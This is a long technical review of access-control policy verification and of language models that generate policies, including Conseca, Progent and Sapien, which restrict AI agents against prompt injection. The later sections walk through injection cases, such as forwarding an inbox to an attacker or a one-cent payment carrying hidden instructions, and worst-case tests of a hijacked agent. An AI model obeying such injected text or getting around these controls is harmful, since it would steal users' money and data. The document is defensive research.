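A company with a simple and important requirement can manage this. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) explain in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* that their software company must be able to prove that its employees can never access customers' data. They built a checker for this property with Z3, a solver from Microsoft. In Android's `neverallow` rules, experts similarly state a few prohibitions that must hold whatever else changes. The hospital could state that no outsider may read a patient's record, but listing everything that each nurse should and shouldn't be able to read would be much harder, because the list would amount to a second policy.

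AWS concluded that most customers wouldn't write properties, so IAM Access Analyzer doesn't require them. The tool, which also drafts policies from logs, uses Zelkova to list who outside a customer's account can reach the resources in it. The customer then decides whether each entry is intended. AWS tells customers that they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask", which is true only because AWS has chosen the question for them. The original version treated everyone in the customer's own account as trusted, so it wouldn't have listed a nurse who could read another ward's letters. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AWS was working on a way for customers to audit access within their accounts.

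Even deciding whether a file store is public required a definition. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS treats a policy as public if it grants access beyond a limited set of trusted accounts, networks or users. A hospital might reasonably allow a range of several hundred network addresses, and counting each address as a separate party could make the policy look public. AWS therefore had to decide how many addresses are too many. It is worth having experts debate such details for a single yes-or-no label that every customer sees, but nobody will do that for each hospital's ward rule.

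A solver also works only with the facts in the policy or its schema. Fisler and Krishnamurthi's professors forgot that a job applicant who joins the faculty could later read the letters about their own application. If the policy doesn't record who a letter is about, a solver can't produce this case as a counterexample. Comparing two versions of the policy wouldn't help either, because both would leave out that fact.

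There is little evidence on whether administrators can write properties or understand the results. The evaluations of Margrave, Zelkova and Cedar measured speed and correctness, but not how many mistakes ordinary administrators made with the tools. *Why Do Policy Languages Feel So Hard?* (2025), a blog post about Permit.io's survey, reports that more than half of the developers surveyed had never used a popular policy language. It suggests that one reason is the lack of immediate feedback, because a developer may have to construct a whole request to find out what a policy does.

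Counterexamples could supply some of that feedback, since people can understand "Aaron can no longer see his own lists" without knowing any logic. The Multiview experiment comes closest to testing this idea. Participants made far fewer insecure repairs when the tool showed them who else would gain access. They were fixing one refused request at a time, which is much easier than judging a whole policy, but the result suggests that people can recognise unwanted access when a tool shows them a specific case.

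## Language models that write policies for applications

A solver can only analyse a policy that somebody has already written. Long before language models could write policies, researchers tried to automate the writing by deriving rules from an organization's existing permissions or written requirements.

### Mining rules from old permissions and documents

Policy mining turns a list of who can access what into attribute rules. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) describes an algorithm that starts with narrow rules for individual permissions, then generalizes and merges them. The algorithm could derive the ward rule from a hospital's access lists and staff directory, because nearly every nurse on a patient's list works on that patient's ward.

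The lists also contain old mistakes. Suppose a nurse moved from ward 8 to ward 7, and nobody removed her name from the 25 lists on ward 8. No general rule about wards explains these permissions, so the algorithm covers them with a poor rule that applies to little else. Xu and Stoller report permissions that only poor rules cover as suspected errors. The user can tune the report by guessing what share of permissions is wrong, such as 3%. But a nurse who officially helps out on ward 8 would look the same as one who kept her old access, so a person has to judge each case. Xu and Stoller's *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) adds a third possibility, that the permission is right and the recorded attribute is wrong.

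A mistake that affects everyone is harder to find. If the hospital never wrote a staff-privacy rule, all nurses can read the records of colleagues on their ward. This access fits a general rule, so mining would copy it into the new policy without reporting it as a mistake.

Written requirements are closer to what the organization wants, but they are harder to process. Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 49 publications on graphical policy editors and on programs that extract rules from prose. They concluded that the programs made too many errors to be used without a human expert. Editors can also lead to errors if they have no field for conditions. An administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer only from 9 to 5 may end up letting him use it at any time.

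### Reparo: policies from code, comments and documentation

Many applications have neither a reliable list of permissions nor a document that states the rules. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to work out the rules from a program's repository, which holds its code and documentation. They gathered 228 public GitHub repositories, of which 53 use Cedar, 75 use OpenFGA and 100 use Rego.

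One of the applications is a bookstore. According to its introductory file, publishers can view their own books, but the file doesn't define "own". The code sets each book's owner to the publisher's username, and the schema includes an owner for each book. Together, these fragments give the condition `principal == resource.owner`. A comment elsewhere in the code adds an exception for the publisher Dante, who may view a particular book of William's.

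Reparo first searches the repository for such fragments. It ranks pieces of code, comments and documentation by how well their words match the application's schema. OpenFGA and Rego have no separate schema, so for those languages it uses the developers' own policy instead. It then removes any passage that contains the policy, so the model can't copy it.

Next, a model writes a new policy from these fragments. Mostofa and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and gave them the language's grammar and examples of common errors. They instructed the models to follow the code if the fragments contradict each other. This is a sensible default, but it has the same weakness as mining, because a check that a programmer forgot will also be missing from the policy.

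The language's checker then examines the result, and the model repairs any errors. In the bookstore, customers who have been members for at least two years may view premium offers, but the length of membership is an optional attribute. Cedar's validator rejected a rule that used this attribute without testing whether it was present, and the model added the test. In a preliminary experiment, models given the checker's error message repaired 49 of 51 invalid policies or statements, while models given three valid policies from other repositories instead of the message repaired none.

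Finally, a different model, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2, writes tests from the same fragments. Each test is a request with an expected answer. For example, a request by William to view his own book should be allowed. Reparo runs the tests on the generated policy and measures how often the policy's decisions match the expected answers. The whole process takes about five minutes and costs $0.55 to $1.57 per repository.

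### Valid policies and right decisions

The table gives the results for all 228 repositories. The ranges cover the different combinations of models.

| | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' policies that fail the checker | 55.7% | 40.6% | 52.7% |
| Generated policies that pass it after repair | 99.1–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Decision agreement | 82.0–86.5% | 98.2–99.6% | 76.3–80.2% |
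| Sampled tests that two reviewers found correct | 93.1% | 96.9% | 91.5% |

The first two rows make the developers look worse than they probably are. Reparo could use the checker's messages to repair its policies, while the developers' policies were checked as written. Some failures also have little to do with access. A monitoring platform with 75,000 stars failed only because a small configuration file was missing, and its four policy files passed unchanged once Mostofa and colleagues added one. The 55.7% for Cedar counts individual statements, so a few repositories with many bad statements could account for much of it.

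In all three languages, nearly all the policies are valid, but decision agreement varies widely. The difficulty of the tests explains much of the difference. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depend on at most one condition, such as whether a user belongs to a group, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depend on six or more.

Cedar's decision agreement means that the policy and the tests would disagree on between 135 and 180 of every 1,000 test requests. But about 69 of those 1,000 tests would be faulty, going by the reviewers' sample. If the faulty tests expect the wrong answers, the policy is right where it disagrees with them and wrong where it agrees. In the best case, it disagrees with all 69, and 135 − 69 = 66 of its decisions are wrong. In the worst case, it agrees with all 69, and 180 + 69 = 249 are wrong.

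| Per 1,000 test requests | Cedar | OpenFGA | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and test disagree | 135–180 | 4–18 | 198–237 |
| Faulty tests | 69 | 31 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions by the policy | 66–249 | 13–49 | 113–322 |

OpenFGA has more faulty tests than disagreements, so the policy must have agreed with some of the faulty ones. These estimates are rough because the reviewers looked at only 130 tests per language. They also rejected tests for other reasons, such as missing information, so some "faulty" tests may have expected the right answer. The tests also differ from typical traffic, since about half expect a refusal, whereas most requests in a working hospital are probably routine and legitimate. Even so, a hospital couldn't put a policy into use without review if 66 of 1,000 decisions might be wrong, especially since the agreement figures don't distinguish a wrong refusal from a wrong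 permission.

The tests also leave parts of each policy untested. Both models' tests combined reached only 71% to 75% of the Cedar rules. For OpenFGA and Rego, the test writer takes the names of relations or inputs from the generated policy, so it can't test anything the policy left out entirely. On the monitoring platform, Claude Sonnet 5's policy agreed with 57 of 58 tests, although it covered only one of the application's modules because the search hadn't found the evidence for the others.

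### When two models make the same mistake

Mostofa and colleagues use different models for the policy and the tests because a model tends to favour output that resembles its own. This helps when one model has a weakness that the other lacks, but not when the evidence is wrong or incomplete. If the search had missed the comment about Dante, both models would probably have concluded that Dante can't view William's book. The policy and the test would then have been wrong in the same way, so the policy would have passed.

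Models may also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The correlation was substantial, and higher for more accurate models. An access decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are wrong about the same request always agree. The relevant measure for access decisions is therefore how often both models are wrong about the same request.

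Suppose a policy is wrong on 100 of 1,000 requests and the tests are wrong on 50. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about five requests, and decision agreement is 86%. If the tests are wrong only where the policy is also wrong, agreement rises to 95%. The policy makes the same number of errors in both cases, but agreement is higher when the tests share more of them.

One step in Reparo probably makes this worse. When a policy and a test disagree, the test model rechecks the evidence and corrects the test if it had misread something. In the bookstore, this fixed a test that had wrongly expected a refusal. But a faulty test that agrees with the policy isn't rechecked, so the faulty tests that remain are more likely to agree with the policy. This makes the upper half of the ranges in the table more plausible than the lower half.

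A photo-sharing application in the collection shows how hard such cases are to judge. The developers' policy let one user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policies let any logged-in user view it, and they passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues count this as an improvement that extends access to the intended people, and judging by the album's name, they are probably right. If it had been a family album, the same change would have been a leak. The models never saw the name JoePublic, so tests based on the same evidence would probably not have revealed the leak.

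### Policies from written requirements

A model given written requirements doesn't have to guess them from code, but it can still misread them. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave 375 written requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and asked for Cedar policies. All of Claude Opus 5's policies and 97.9% of GPT-6 Astra's were valid, but only 30.7% and 33.6%, respectively, passed every check of what the policy should allow and refuse.

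In one of their examples, a company lets its finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the company's network. An obvious way to write this exception is to add a separate rule for requests from the network. That rule is valid Cedar, but it lets managers on the network issue payments outside business hours.

The test was strict, because a policy failed if it missed a single check and the models had only one attempt, with no feedback. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. Another automated system wrote the checks, so some of the failed policies may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the gap between validity and correctness is too large for these factors to explain fully.

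#### Breaking the task into steps

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, list four errors that neither Rego's compiler nor its style checker detects:

- The model turns a prohibition into a mere default refusal. If it did this with the staff-privacy rule, the ward rule would still open a colleague's record.
- It drops a qualifier such as "for their team".
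- It replaces a particular person with a role, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- It leaves out the default answer, so the policy returns "undefined" for requests that no rule covers, and some enforcement points treat that as permission.

In their system, the model first extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from a sentence and compares them with a list of terms the organization uses. It then writes the rule in Rego. A separate program looks for phrases such as "their own records" in the original sentence and sends the rule back if it has no matching condition.

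The step-by-step system produced a policy that passed all the tests for 50.3% of 372 sentences from requirements documents, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the difference comes from how many sentences each method attempted. The single prompt produced Rego for only 77, while the step-by-step system attempted 206 and rejected the other 166 because it couldn't identify a subject, action or resource. On the 77 sentences that both attempted, the step-by-step system succeeded on 90.9% and the single prompt on 74.0%. The steps also helped with dangerous errors, although the numbers are tiny. The step-by-step system wrote a proper deny rule for seven of eight prohibitions, compared with three for the single prompt.

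The tests in this study are weaker evidence than Reparo's because they are derived from the same extracted parts as the policy. The system also reads the finished rule and adds whatever the rule requires to the test request. If the model reduces "the assigned nurse" to "nurse", for example, the rule admits every nurse. The test then checks that a nurse's request is permitted, and the policy passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say their measure doesn't establish that a policy has the intended meaning, and they plan to separate the tests from the policy.

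#### Translating the rules back into English

A person who can't read a policy language can still compare two English sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) builds on this to check policies extracted from written requirements. Next Generation Access Control is a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and permissions. A language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence of the requirements, and an ordinary program turns the forms into the graph. The program then writes each rule as an English sentence, and a model acting as judge compares it with the original sentence.

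Comparing the sentences can catch errors that leave the graph well formed. For example, a sentence may let someone see only a patient's medical identifier, while the rule gives access to the whole record. Habib and colleagues planted 120 errors of this kind. Structural checks found 11 of them, and comparing the sentences found 109.

They also applied the method to 714 real sentences, in which the model had made 31 serious errors. The judge and a few fixed checks flagged 75 sentences, or 10.5%, for human review. Of these, 26 contained serious errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. A random sample of 75 sentences would have contained only about three of the serious errors. The researchers decided what counted as an error themselves, with a language model's help, but did not know which system had produced each rule.

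In three of the five errors that the method missed, the rule had lost a condition. These rules looked right because they stayed close to the original wording. Such errors are worrying because a lost condition can give someone access at the wrong time.

The judge was the same model that had filled in the forms, so Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another family. The first judge had missed five of the 31 errors and the second missed seven, with four missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about one (31 × 5/31 × 7/31 ≈ 1.1). The numbers are small, and both judges used the same fixed checks, which explains some of the overlap. Still, the second model helped much less than one might expect, because some errors are hard to detect.

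The method also compares each rule only with its own sentence. The ward rule and the staff-privacy rule would both pass because each matches its sentence. People can only notice the missing exception for staff treating a colleague by reading the two rules together.

### IAM Policy Autopilot: deriving permissions without a model

Part of the policy for a program that runs on AWS follows from its code, because each call to an AWS service needs certain permissions. Filieri and colleagues built IAM Policy Autopilot, which works out these permissions without a language model. They name three ways language models fail at this task: leaving out permissions the program needs, restricting permissions to resource names or conditions that are too narrow, and inventing content, such as the nonexistent condition `redshift-data:DbName`. All three errors stop the program from working.

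Autopilot searches the source code for calls to AWS. The name of a call is often ambiguous, so Autopilot also uses the call's parameters to identify the service. For example, both S3 and a media service have an operation called `PutObject`, but only the S3 version accepts a parameter called `Bucket`. Autopilot then looks up the necessary permissions in AWS's reference data. It adds the permissions for any further services that the first one calls on the program's behalf, and repeats this until it finds no more. For each permission, it records the line of code that requires it, so a reviewer can see why it is needed. The same code always gives the same policy unless AWS's data changes.

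Filieri and colleagues compared Autopilot with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten small programs, each written in four programming languages. Autopilot's policies let nine of the ten run. When the prompt only asked for a working policy, 25% of Claude's policies worked, often because the model had left placeholders where resource names should be in the others. Telling the model to use a wildcard for unknown names raised this to 90%, and adding irrelevant project files to the prompt lowered it to 83%. Many of the model's failures were therefore easy to prevent, and newer models may need less help. But one program failed with nearly every model-written policy, because the model overlooked the indirect permission for an encryption key.

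The model's policies were also tighter. They allowed about 1.45 times as many actions as the program needed, compared with 2.2 to 4.4 times for Autopilot, depending on the programming language. The best possible selection of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many as needed.

The second test used a chatbot application whose developers had written their own policies. Autopilot's policies worked for 11 of the application's 12 components. The model's policies, with the wildcard instruction, worked for the same 11 in all five trials. Both had trouble with the twelfth. Autopilot missed a permission because the program made the call through a helper library. The model included that permission but restricted it to a name pattern that didn't match the real resource. Filieri and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with Autopilot listing the actions and a model narrowing the resources,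 but they haven't tested this yet.

The paper also reports that Autopilot's policies contained about 60% fewer permissions than the developers' policies. But its table shows 586 actions for Autopilot and 937 for the developers, which means that Autopilot had 37% fewer, or that the developers had 60% more. One component accounts for most of the gap, and without it the difference is 14%. These counts also ignore which resources a policy covers. Autopilot uses wildcards for most resource names, while the developers named specific resources, so a policy with fewer actions may still give access to more files.

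Code shows only what a program does. If a programmer has left in a call that deletes patients' letters, Autopilot will add the permission to delete them. The record of which line needs the permission would help a reviewer notice this only if the reviewer knows the program isn't supposed to delete letters.

### Stating what the policy should do

Models and tools such as Autopilot now handle most of the syntax, so someone who has never learned Cedar can get a valid first draft in minutes for about a dollar. This addresses one complaint about XACML, that companies couldn't write rules without vendors' tools. The draft also gives people specific rules to question, which is easier than thinking of every rule unaided. But someone still has to know what the organization wants and check that the draft matches it. Checking may even become harder, because the reviewer didn't write the rules and a valid,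 tidy policy looks trustworthy.

A developer can state the intended policy as a list of requests, each marked allow or deny. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) used such lists to try to repair 282 faulty AWS policies that people had posted on a help forum. A solver finds the statements responsible for each wrong decision, a model rewrites the policy, and the solver checks it again, for up to five rounds. With ten requests on the list, CloudFix fully repaired 84.0% of the policies, compared with 48.2% when the model wasn't told which statements were at fault. CloudFix's repair rate fell to 54.3% with 30 requests and 2.5% with 50.

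The model was CodeLlama, which is small and fairly old, and some of its repairs failed, for example by dropping a restriction on network addresses. A current model would probably manage longer lists, but the list would be a problem even with a perfect model. Ten requests cover very little of a hospital's policy, and the longer the list, the more of the policy someone has to work out by hand. Hall and colleagues generated most of their lists automatically, but a hospital could do that only if it already had a correct policy.

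*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, to approve small statements before the model writes the policy. Each statement covers one sentence of the requirements. If the requirements list several people who may download a file, AutoCedar also asks whether the list is complete. It calculates limits from the approved statements, and Cedar's solver checks that the policy stays within them. When a requirement changes, the reviewer has to recheck only the statements it affects.

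AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It produced no policy in three cases. In the other 19, its policy passed every check despite differing from the correct one, because the solver can only compare a policy with the approved statements.

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. A musician wants to let the members of her band download her new album. One way to record membership is to give each user a role, such as "band member". The rule reads naturally and passes every later check, but it lets the members of any band download the album. The reviewer has to notice the problem when approving the list of attributes, before there is any policy to test.

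## Policies generated for each agent task: Conseca, Progent and Sapien

The developer of a music site can take time to review one policy and then use it for years, but a general-purpose agent needs a new policy for each request, while the user waits. Conseca, Progent and Sapien are research systems in which a language model, the policy generator, writes this task-specific policy and ordinary code enforces it. They differ mainly in what their policies can express and what the policy generator may read.

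### Conseca

In January 2025, Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google proposed Conseca, which writes a policy before the agent starts work. The policy generator reads the user's request, the documentation of the agent's tools and anything else the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted information included the date, the users' names and email addresses, and the names of files and folders. The generator doesn't read the contents of emails or files, because an attacker could have put instructions there. The agent still reads those contents, which it needs for tasks such as summarizing an email.

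For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The generator forbids deleting emails and writes a rule for sending them, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
send_email
  sender     must match   alice
  recipient  must match   @work\.com
  subject    must match   urgent
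```

A program compares each tool call with these patterns. No model takes part in the decision, so injected text can't change it. If the program refuses a call, it returns the written reason to the agent, which can try something else.

Conseca also relies on experts, possibly automated ones, to audit the policy by checking that the written reasons match the rules. In this example, the reason given for the rule is that the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. It even accepts `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain, because the prototype looks for the pattern anywhere in the address. The rule is also too strict about subject lines, since it blocks a reply with the subject "Re: server down".

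With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 file and email tasks, two fewer than without a policy and about as many as under the fixed policy that blocked only deletion. Some tasks failed because the policy denied an unnecessary step, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent found no other way to finish. Unlike the looser fixed policy, Conseca stopped the agent from forwarding messages about security vulnerabilities, except when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the test used a single planted email and a basic agent.

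The exception reflects what Tsai and Bagdasarian call a fundamental limitation. If a user asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the manager's email, the generator can't predict the necessary actions without reading the email.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by rewriting the policy while the agent works. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email.

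| What the agent has just learned | Change to the policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account | Allow reading emails, looking up the account and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow posting only to "alice" | Narrowing |
| A message contains the injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | Allow sending emails, if the injection fools the generator | Expansion |

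Each rule names one tool and limits its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. An SMT solver can compare two versions of such a policy, as Zelkova does for AWS policies. Progent applies the new version automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't, and otherwise requires approval. An injected instruction can therefore influence what the generator proposes, but it can't add a permission without approval.

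This guarantee depends on sound approval decisions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax its constraints. To test this case, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

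The initial policy accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject malicious addresses. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do after the task began.

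Attack success rates like these also depend on how easily the injections fool the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without a defence. A low rate can therefore mean that the policy blocked the attacks or that the agent ignored them.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent caused little or no loss of completed tasks, but a later test by another group found a large loss. In *ActGov* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran Progent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 81.6% of tasks with Progent and 87.8% without a defence. On the *AgentDyn* benchmark (2026), whose open-ended tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way, completion fell from 76.7% to 21.7%. Zhang and colleagues were testing Progent as a rival to their own system, so they had little reason to tune it.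 But *DRIFT* (2025), which presents another rival system, also reports that every defence tested did poorly on AgentDyn. Tasks like these are the main reason to update a policy, so this is a serious weakness.

### The refund under three kinds of policy

Progent's rules apply to one tool call at a time, while Sapien's policies cover whole sequences of calls. Tiffany and colleagues at Google presented Sapien in October 2026, and Tsai and Bagdasarian are among its developers. The developers illustrate the difference with a request to refund the person who sent the user money last week.

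The simplest task-specific policy is an allowlist of tools. The refund needs `list_transactions` and `send_money`, so the policy allows those two and blocks everything else. A hijacked agent can't send emails under this policy, but it can send the user's whole balance to anyone.

Limits on the arguments don't solve the problem, because the generator isn't given the sender or the amount of the payment. It could set a maximum amount, but one high enough to allow the refund would also allow a theft of the same size.

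A stateful policy can refer to what the agent has already done and learned. In Sapien's notation, it could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_received_last_week))
```

The dot means "then", so the agent must list the transactions before it can pay, and it can pay only once. `@history` stores the list in a variable. The generator also writes the two predicates, which are short Python functions that look up the proposed recipient and amount in the stored list.

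This is much tighter than the allowlist, but it still has a gap because each predicate checks only one argument. Suppose Ana sent the user $500 last week and a stranger sent one cent, with an injected instruction in the payment reference. The stranger then counts as a valid recipient and $500 as a valid amount, so a hijacked agent could send the stranger $500. Tiffany and colleagues describe the ideal rule in much the same terms, as one that allows a payment to a sender and for an amount that appear in last week's transactions.

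#### Sequences and bound variables

Besides "then", Sapien's language has operators for a choice between calls, for repetition, and for subtasks whose steps the agent may interleave in any order. If the agent repeats a call, such as reading an email, the variable collects all the results. A policy can therefore let the agent read any number of emails but forward only one, which must be from Acme and among those it has read.

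Interleaving subtasks makes enforcement harder. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accountants and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks start with an inbox search. When the agent searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme", the enforcement program can't determine which subtask each search belongs to, so it tracks both possibilities. When the agent then tries to forward an email, the predicate requires an Acme invoice from the search that belongs to the forwarding subtask. Only one possibility fits, so the program drops the other. From then on, the agent may reply only to a message from the search for Bob.

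#### Deferred parts

If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, the generator can't write rules for them in advance. Instead, it allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves a hole in the policy:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

After the agent fetches the page, Sapien sends the page's text to the generator as a new instruction and inserts the resulting rules into the hole. If the page lists two errands, the agent gets permission for those two. Without the hole, the policy would have to allow every tool after the fetch.

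#### Questions to a model judge

Some conditions depend on what a text means. If the user wants a summary of `notes.md` emailed to Alice, code can check the recipient, but not whether the email is a faithful summary. The policy can leave that yes-or-no question to another model, which sees only the notes and the proposed email. An instruction injected into the notes may fool this model, but the model's approval can't override the other rules, so the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice.

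### What Sapien costs the user

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, most of which take no more than five turns. They also tested it on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with 32 applications and more than 600 tools. They used four models, and in each run the same model served as both the agent and the policy generator.

On AgentDojo, the agents completed between one and five fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its rate without a policy. The other three models ran only a random sample of 20 tasks because of the cost. On that sample, the four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

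Most losses came from wrong guesses about data the generator hadn't seen. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". In another task, a judge refused to let the agent change a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a one-time payment.

The allowlist has looser rules than Sapien but did worse on Toolathlon. Its generator has to allow or forbid a sensitive tool for the whole task, and often forbids it as a precaution. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list it had received by email. The list asked for a reply, but the allowlist blocked sending emails, so the task failed. Sapien left a hole in its policy, read the list and then allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list.

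Writing a Sapien policy takes much longer than writing an allowlist. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average, depending on the model. The average task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On Toolathlon's long tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds. A user might accept two extra minutes on a ten-minute job, but probably not a minute's wait before the agent answers a simple question about the calendar.

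### Testing a policy against a fully hijacked agent

Most studies of prompt injection plant instructions and count how often the agent carries them out. Tiffany and colleagues wanted to measure the policy separately from the agent's own resistance to injection, so they assumed the attacker already controls the agent. They asked whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

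Each test combines a user's task with one such goal. The attacker doesn't influence the initial policy, because the generator sees no hostile text when it writes it. The test assumes the worst case for everything else: the agent proposes whatever calls the attacker wants, every judge returns yes, and any deferred part of the policy that depends on the attacker's text allows all tools.

Tiffany and colleagues decided most cases automatically. If the policy forbids a tool the attack needs, the attack fails. If the policy allows the sequence of calls that the benchmark lists for the attack, it succeeds. For other cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash used the policy and the goal to search for a sequence that would work. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

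| Share of attacks ruled out | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| All of Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The results on the two benchmarks differ so much because the researchers chose the attack goals differently. For AgentDojo, they paired every task with every goal in the same setting, so many attacks need a tool that the task doesn't use, and an allowlist is enough to stop those. Toolathlon had no attacks, so they wrote goals that target the tools and data each task needs. A real attacker would choose goals that are likely to work, so the Toolathlon result is the better guide to a determined attack. The range of 62 to 85% isn't a reliable way to rank the models, because it comes from 40 attacks per model and Claude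 Sonnet 5 had the lowest score on Toolathlon but the highest on AgentDojo.

More than 80% of the attacks that remain on each benchmark depend on the meaning of a text. For example, a user asks the agent to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire". The agent has to write the summary file to do its job, so no rule about tools or file names can prevent the lie. A judge might notice it, but the test assumes that the attacker has fooled the judge, so some of these attacks would fail in practice. Many of the successful attacks on AgentDojo are also fairly harmless. In 36% of them, the attacker only wants the agent to output a particular sentence, which involves no tool call that Sapien could block.

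Another 16% on AgentDojo succeed because Sapien often lets an agent read anything, including a web page chosen by the attacker. The rest, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, succeed because the generator wrote a looser policy than it could have. One policy specified which payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Cedar's validator rejects that kind of mistake, and Tiffany and colleagues note that checking policies against the tools' definitions would catch it.

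The test covers only attacks. Tiffany and colleagues also want Sapien to stop agents that empty an inbox by mistake, but they didn't measure how often it does. Sapien may be worse at stopping mistakes, because models tend to make the same errors, and the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent. If the model misreads "delete the old drafts" as "delete all drafts", the policy will probably allow the agent to delete them all.

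### Can an isolated generator be trusted?

Tiffany and colleagues defend using one language model to write the rules that restrain another, on the grounds that the policy generator has a much safer job than the agent. The generator reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker cannot reach it. It also translates one request into one policy, whereas an agent takes dozens of steps and can drift further from its task with each one.

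The argument for isolation is sound, because an email can't influence a model that never reads it. But isolation doesn't ensure that the policy is correct, and it keeps attackers from influencing the policy only under conditions that won't always hold.

Sapien needs the user's request to be specific. If a user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien permits every action that could reasonably be part of that, including harmful ones. If the user asks for a reply to Bob and two people called Bob have written, the policy allows a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could detect vague requests and ask the user to clarify, but it doesn't yet. People delegate work partly to avoid spelling it out, so such requests are likely to be common.

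Sapien assumes that every tool behaves as documented, which is reasonable if one company writes all the tools. But many agents use tools from outside suppliers, and the generator treats those suppliers' descriptions as trusted text. A malicious supplier could put instructions to the generator in a description. Honest suppliers also make mistakes, as AWS did in its public documentation.

When a request leaves some instructions to an outside source, such as a web page or a to-do list, the policy generator has to read that source and is no longer isolated from outside text. Tiffany and colleagues reply that a user who tells the agent to follow a web page has delegated the instructions to that page, as if they had copied its text into the request. An attacker who can edit the to-do list doesn't need a prompt injection, since they can add a task.

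That is convincing for a private list that only the user can edit, but less so for a shared page or an email thread, where the user may trust one author without trusting everyone who can add a line. Progent also reads outside text when it updates a policy, but it has an advantage here because its solver detects any new permission and holds it for approval. Sapien adds the new rules without approval. In the worst-case test, Tiffany and colleagues count such attacks as successful, so the published figures already include this weakness.

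### Conseca's auditable reasons and Sapien's missing auditor

Tsai and Bagdasarian designed Conseca's policies so that people could verify them. The user can approve a policy before the agent starts, and an expert can examine the log later. Tsai and Bagdasarian admitted, however, that generated policies are "less auditable" than rules written by experts. Less than two years later, the Sapien paper concludes that today's models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

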